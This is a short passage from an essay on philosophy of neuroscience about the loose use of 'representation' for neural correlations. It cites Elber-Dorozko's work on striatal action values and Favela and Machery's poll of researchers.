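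Elber-Dorozko's own work on action values shows where this tolerance should stop. Calling some neurons in the striatum representations of value did no harm while researchers were still finding out what the neurons responded to, but it became a problem when others treated the finding as evidence that animals choose by calculating values.

The poll suggests that authors share the blame for such misunderstandings with careless readers. An author who thinks of a representation as something the brain uses may imply such use when the evidence shows only a correlation. A catalogue would help if authors consulted it, but those who report only correlations could simply write "carries information about", as they could in a study of the pulse. Favela and Machery's results suggest that neuroscientists and psychologists would readily accept this change.
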